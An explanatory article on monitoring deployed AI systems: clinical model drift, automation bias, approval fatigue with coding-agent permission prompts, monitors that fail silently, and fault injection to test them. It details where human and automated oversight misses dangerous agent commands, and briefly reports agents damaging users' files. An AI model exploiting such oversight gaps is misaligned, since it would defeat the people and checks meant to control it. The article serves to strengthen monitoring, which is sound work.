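|---|---|---|
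| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version is clearly better, but about three in four or more of the patients it flags don't have sepsis. The test also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the 60% sensitivity there amounts to detecting about 42% of all cases. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

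### Label delay

Label delay is the time between an output and the evidence of whether it was right. Singh says doctors can be sure of sepsis only "after the fact", and a hospital might reasonably wait until a patient goes home before classifying the case.

Label delay adds to the time needed to collect enough cases. The Michigan hospitals had about 8 sepsis cases a day in the 2021 study. At that rate, they would need six or seven days to collect the roughly 52 cases that give a 90% chance of detecting a fall in a model's sensitivity from 60% to 40%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Sepsis patients in the later Michigan data typically stayed about a week, so the hospitals could detect the fall in roughly two weeks. The first version was in use for well over two years before the Michigan study appeared, so label delay explains little of that wait; someone also had to compare the model's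 predictions with the outcomes.

Some labels never arrive. The later study counted a patient as septic only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a case that both the model and the clinicians missed didn't count as a miss. The factory has the reverse problem if it scraps every part the gate rejects, because it never learns how many of them were good.

### When the alert changes the outcome

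A sepsis alert is supposed to prompt treatment, which can prevent the outcome the model predicted. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that a good model therefore appears to perform worse the more it helps.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop a complication without extra treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100:

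| Result of treating the flagged patients | Complications on record | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents none | 100, of which 80 flagged | 80% | 40% |
| Prevents half | 60, of which 40 flagged | 67% | 20% |
| Prevents all | 20, none flagged | 0% | 0% |

The model is equally good in every row. A hospital that relied on its records might withdraw the model when it was doing the most good. In a simulation by Ansari and colleagues, raising the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points distorted the apparent sensitivity by about 40% of its value and the precision by about 65%.

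They propose a correction. If D is the complication, A an alert, and C the change in the complication rate that the model causes, then:

$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\frac{P(D\text{ and not }A)}{P(D)-C}$$

In the middle row, 60 of the 1,000 patients had a complication, 20 of them without an alert, and the model prevented another 40 complications. The sensitivity is 1 − 0.02/(0.06 + 0.04), or 80%, as it should be. C is difficult to obtain because nobody observes how many complications the model prevented. A hospital has to estimate it from how well the treatment works and how much more often doctors now use it. That estimate is right only if it accounts for everything that affects both treatment and outcome, which no test can confirm. So far the evidence for the method comes from simulations.

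With sepsis, the distortion can also run in the opposite direction, making alerts look more accurate than they are. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and because these are part of the definition of a case, the alert can contribute to the patient being counted as one. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. A large effect is less likely because they found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, and the hospitals were already acting on alerts from the old one.

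A harmful model can even appear to improve. In an example by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients whom a model expects to die soon. These are patients with fast-growing tumours, which happen to respond best to radiotherapy. To put numbers on it, suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones:

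| Policy | Fast-growing: alive after six months | Slow-growing: alive after six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 50 | 70 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 30 | 70 | 0.70 |

A model's predictions can look better even when twenty more patients die within six months. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under quite ordinary conditions, so a hospital can't judge a model's effect from its accuracy alone. It also has to know what treatment patients got before the model was introduced and whether patients now do better.

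The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's output for some randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires fresh data from patients treated without it. But if the model is helping, the hospital is withholding useful care from those patients. The method is also slow. If the Michigan hospitals withheld alerts for 5% of patients, collecting 52 sepsis cases would take about 130 days instead of a week.

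Inspection has no such conflict, because the gate's decision doesn't change whether a part is cracked. The factory can send a random sample of rejected parts to the microscope at no risk to anyone.

### Monitoring in practice and in law

To learn which of these methods companies use, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people who work on such systems:

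| Main method of monitoring | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Automated | 47% |
| Manual | 19% |
| User feedback | 9% |
| A combination | 2% |
| None | 23% |

Among respondents, 44% said they needed one or two days to find and fix a problem, and about 40% said they needed three days or more. These times include slow responses and overloaded servers, which are easier to notice than wrong answers, and exclude faults that respondents never found. About one respondent in ten reported no problems but also did no monitoring, so their answers are weak evidence that no problems occurred.

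The survey may also overstate how common monitoring is. The researchers recruited mostly through LinkedIn, and over a third of respondents lived in Pakistan. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use had no monitoring. Respondents often checked generative AI outputs by hand because they couldn't find suitable tools.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found only 9% of medical AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after release.

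The European Union's AI Act requires such a plan for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies with the Act. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 72 calls for "active" and "systematic" data collection, so waiting for complaints probably wouldn't be enough. The article doesn't set a sample size or a permitted error rate.

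## Responding to an alarm, and testing the monitor itself

A process supervisor restarts any process that fails, but a restart rarely helps when a learned model is wrong, because the same weights give the same answer. An operator has other options, and the right one depends on the fault, the time available and how often the alarm is false.

Most of the times in the table below come from the inspection line and the braking car. The time for handing over to a person comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which measured how long volunteers took to approve or deny an agent's next action. The medians ranged from 16 to 39 seconds, depending on how much the screen showed.

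| Response | Fault it suits | Time needed | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Deadlock, memory leak, corrupted memory | At least 22 seconds on the inspection line | Stops the service and can erase evidence |
| Retry | Error that varies from one attempt to the next | A tenth of a second for a photograph, seconds for a language model | Can repeat an action, such as a refund |
| Withhold the answer | One doubtful output that nobody needs at once | Almost none | Blocks right answers after false alarms |
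| Roll back | Fault that arrived with a recent change | Minutes if the old version is ready, but finding the change can take weeks | Brings back faults that the change had repaired |
| Switch to a fallback | Failure of a complex component that a simpler one can replace | Half a second in the braking example | Worse service, or a fallback that is itself broken |
| Stop safely | Lasting fault with an unknown cause | Seconds for a conveyor belt, up to several minutes for a car | Lost production, or danger if the system stops in the wrong place |
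| Hand over to a person | Case that needs judgement or more information | 16 to 39 seconds per decision | Delay, and approval of a wrong output |

If the lens is smeared, the factory should stop the belt and clean the camera. It can send the new supplier's parts to inspectors until it has retrained the model. Rolling back the software update would fix the shifted labels.

Responses can also cause failures. In the personal assistant that Wu runs, a new retry routine silently killed twenty of the scripts that called it. *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, a follow-up study by Wu (2026), describes a quality check that withheld a correct report because the report's format had changed four months earlier. In another incident, one of two message channels was down for eight hours. The delivery program treated every message as undelivered and sent duplicates, although the other channel had delivered everything.

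### Systems that can stop and systems that can't

Stopping the belt puts the inspection line in a safe state because no more parts get through, and a false alarm loses only production. Suppose a ten-minute stop costs as much as 1,000 manual checks. With a smeared lens, the line misses 360 defects an hour. If each missed defect costs as much as 50 checks, running for another hour costs as much as 18,000 checks. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1,000/18,000, or about 1 in 18.

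An underweight part labelled "good" easily meets that standard, because the healthy line never produces one.

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can enter a safe state and stay there, and fail-operational if it has to keep working after a fault. An aircraft in flight has no safe state to enter, so the F-16's collision-avoidance system takes control and pulls up instead of shutting down. A car can stop, but stopping in a fast lane or a tunnel is dangerous. A fail-operational system needs a fallback that is ready before the alarm. False alarms are also more dangerous in such systems, since a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit by a lorry close behind it.

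Switching off an AI component doesn't always stop the process it serves. If a hospital turns off a faulty sepsis model, patients still develop sepsis, and doctors who had come to rely on the alerts may be slower to notice it. An agent switched off halfway through a task may have cancelled a customer's order without issuing the refund.

### How well people catch errors

Handing an output to a person helps only if the person notices the error, and automation bias makes that less likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the automated aid didn't flag. An inspector makes the first kind of error by agreeing with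 a wrong "good" label, and the second by examining only flagged parts and so missing a crack in an unflagged one.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

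The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, but not how much of the gap is due to bias. The comparison group had correct answers to copy, so some of the gap may come from good advice improving that group's diagnoses. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

A monitor can help the person who checks an AI's answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit may be smaller for errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, because the other models may make the same errors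 and the light may then be green.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found the largest effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced readers gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

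*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. The person's background also seems to matter. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the odds of following wrong AI advice on an easy task were about 61% lower for people at the US military academy at West Point than for the general public.

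People also miss some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. No group worked without suggestions, so the 31% may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as trust in AI.

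The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence that people correct fewer errors when correcting takes effort. The experiment does show this, but workers who had to type in the right figure were slightly more accurate overall than those who did not (68% versus 66%), because they also made fewer corrections to figures that were already right.

### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false alarms tend to stop examining them, which is known as alarm fatigue. Coding agents are a good test of this because many ask permission before each command, and nearly every request is harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the resulting inattention approval fatigue.

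Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of this drop may be because testers who click through quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

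An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so having a person review those as well would have stopped few additional commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. The company also doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this study.

In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script contains.

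People catch more of an agent's violations when the approval prompt gives them more information. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the violations when they saw a short description of the next action, 32.5% when they saw the original instructions and a full log, and 24.2% when they saw the same facts arranged to show the action's consequence. The difference between the last two figures could be chance, so most of the gain came from the added information, not its arrangement. Half the requests in the study were violations, and people who expect one in several hundred may look less closely.

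A monitor's false-alarm rate also determines how many people are needed to check its alarms. In the study by Beck and colleagues, workers took about 48 seconds per table after the first three. At that pace, one inspector could check 75 parts an hour. The monitor for rare errors discussed earlier raises about 1,830 alarms an hour at a 5% false-alarm rate, which would occupy 25 inspectors. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it would raise about 68 alarms an hour, which one inspector could check.

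### Monitors that stop working

A monitor can also fail silently, and its silence looks the same as good news. In addition to its unit tests, Wu's assistant had 827 checks on its own configuration and behaviour. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field of a settings file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. This Python example has the same flaw:

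```python
check = {"name": "no underweight part is labelled good",
         "code": "assert contradictions == 0"}
exec(check.get("script", ""))   # no field named "script", so nothing runs
print("passed")
```

All 67 checks passed for months because running an empty string causes no error. In another incident, a malformed character made a text-processing tool abort and stopped the assistant's watchdog script. The watchdog stayed down for 7 days because nothing was monitoring it.

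Wu's follow-up describes more checks that reported no problem when they were broken. One, meant to detect tampering with an audit log, returned "ok" even if someone had deleted the whole log. A scan for leaked passwords reported "no leaks" both when it found none and when it failed to run.

### Introducing faults on purpose

The remedy is to introduce the fault that a check should catch, confirm that the alarm sounds, and then undo the fault. Wu calls this sabotage validation. It exposed the 67 empty checks when a new check still passed after Wu had broken the thing it tested.

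The factory could do this during a period when it ships no parts:

| Fault introduced | Alarm that should follow |
|---|---|
| Pause the labelling program | Missed heartbeat within 10 seconds |
| Cover the lens so that every label is "good" | No "defective" label for two and a half minutes |
| Shift the labels by one place | An underweight part labelled "good", after 100 seconds on average |
| Unplug the scale | Error from the program that compares weights with labels |

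Testing with the scale unplugged matters because a program with no weights to compare will find no contradictions. The factory should also test the monitor with no fault introduced, since a monitor that always raises an alarm would pass every test in the table.

To test a monitor, engineers need to introduce the fault itself, not the symptom they expect from it. Wu's assistant had an alert that was meant to detect a complete loss of its language models by searching a log for a particular phrase. The alert passed its unit test because the test wrote that phrase into the log. The real program had never written it, so the alert could never have worked.

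One successful test shows that a check is connected, but measuring its sensitivity takes many tests. If a monitor catches 59 test faults out of 59, its operator can be 95% confident that it catches more than 95% of faults, but only of faults like the ones in the test. The calculation is the same as for random audits.

Tests also have to be regular. Suppose the weight comparison breaks about once a year. With a weekly test, it stays broken for an average of 3.5 days before anyone knows, which is about 1% of the year. A test every morning cuts this to about 0.1%.

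The same method works on human reviewers. Anthropic's study planted one dangerous command among ordinary ones, and an operator can likewise add known errors to a review queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

### An automated observer and its ten failures

In a follow-up study, Wu tested whether a program could take over some of the reading that had caught about 70% of the assistant's silent failures. The program, which Wu calls the observer, runs once a day. It uses five fixed rules, each based on a past incident, to search the assistant's output for signs of trouble, such as an error code inside a message. If a rule matches, a language model judges the text and must quote its evidence. Software then discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the text word for word.

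The fixed rules caught all six known failures in a test set and flagged none of four sound texts, but they caught none of four new kinds of failure. The rules were based on the known failures, so catching those again is little evidence of how well the rules generalise. Four sound texts are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 50%. Of 24 past incidents that Wu classified, 16 left no text for the observer to read.

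Wu pre-registered the live trial, which means writing down the rules for decisions and analysis before looking at the data. The observer first ran without affecting anything. On the day of installation it wrongly flagged some repeated star ratings, and after a repair it raised no alarm for 26 days. It could then go live if it met three conditions:

- It had no recurring false alarm that was still unrepaired.
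- It had either caught a real failure or raised no alarms.
- It cost almost nothing on quiet days.

The observer met them and raised no alarm in 12 days of live operation. Its precision was therefore 0/0, which Wu reports as undefined instead of claiming that it made no mistakes. By October 5, 2026, it had still raised no alarm.

An observer that had stopped working would also have met all three conditions. The evidence that this one worked comes from the sabotage tests, in which Wu disabled each rule and confirmed that the failure it guarded against then got through. The pre-registration was also looser than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the paper, Wu set the rules of analysis on July 31, five days after live operation began but before reading the data from it.

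During the study, the observer had ten silent failures of its own:

| Failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Looked in the wrong place for the list of jobs, and for 5 days scanned only three disabled ones | An odd warning in its report led Wu to investigate |
| Read the first 2,000 characters of a sound text and reported that the text was cut off | A person checked the text |
| Saved results from trial runs in the real records | Code audit |
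| Its own tests added invented failures to its score history for about 2 months | Review of the data before going live |
| Its start-up script never loaded the setting that would make it live | Check of the switch before going live |
| Added its verdicts after the step that used them, so they had no effect | Code audit on the first live day |
| Recorded 90% confidence that an alarm was false as 90% confidence that it was real | The same audit |
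| Would have recorded success if it couldn't save its report | Code audit |
| Twice accused a working duplicate filter of failing | A person doubted the report |
| Didn't recognise several failure codes, so a day of total failure would have looked normal | Code audit |

Some of these were flaws that the audits found before they did any damage. Wu and Claude built the observer, judged its results and wrote the paper together, so the count has the same weakness as the earlier study's. But the ten failures are more believable than a good score would be, because they make Wu and Claude's own work look worse.

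### Who watches the monitor

An operator can check a monitor without needing an endless chain of monitors to judge one another. A conventional watchdog can check that the monitor is running, and injected faults can test whether it judges outputs correctly. The watchdog doesn't judge outputs, so an engineer can test it by stopping the monitor's heartbeat.

Wu repaired the dead watchdog by having the script update a file as its heartbeat and having an independent job check the file's age.

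The watchdog should also run on separate equipment. Wu's observer and its watchdog share one computer, and both stopped when somebody shut it down in August. A second machine that checked for a daily message would have detected the shutdown. Alarms need an independent route as well. During a nine-hour outage of the assistant's message gateway, a filter for quiet hours blocked the alerts on both channels, including the emergency one. Wu now reports gateway failures by a route that doesn't depend on the gateway.

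Fault injection tests a monitor only against faults that someone has thought of. Wu reviewed 15 of the assistant's incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of them, while the checks added afterwards would stop 13 from recurring. Twelve of the incidents involved something that no check had ever covered, and an engineer who hadn't thought to check for a fault wouldn't have thought to inject it either.
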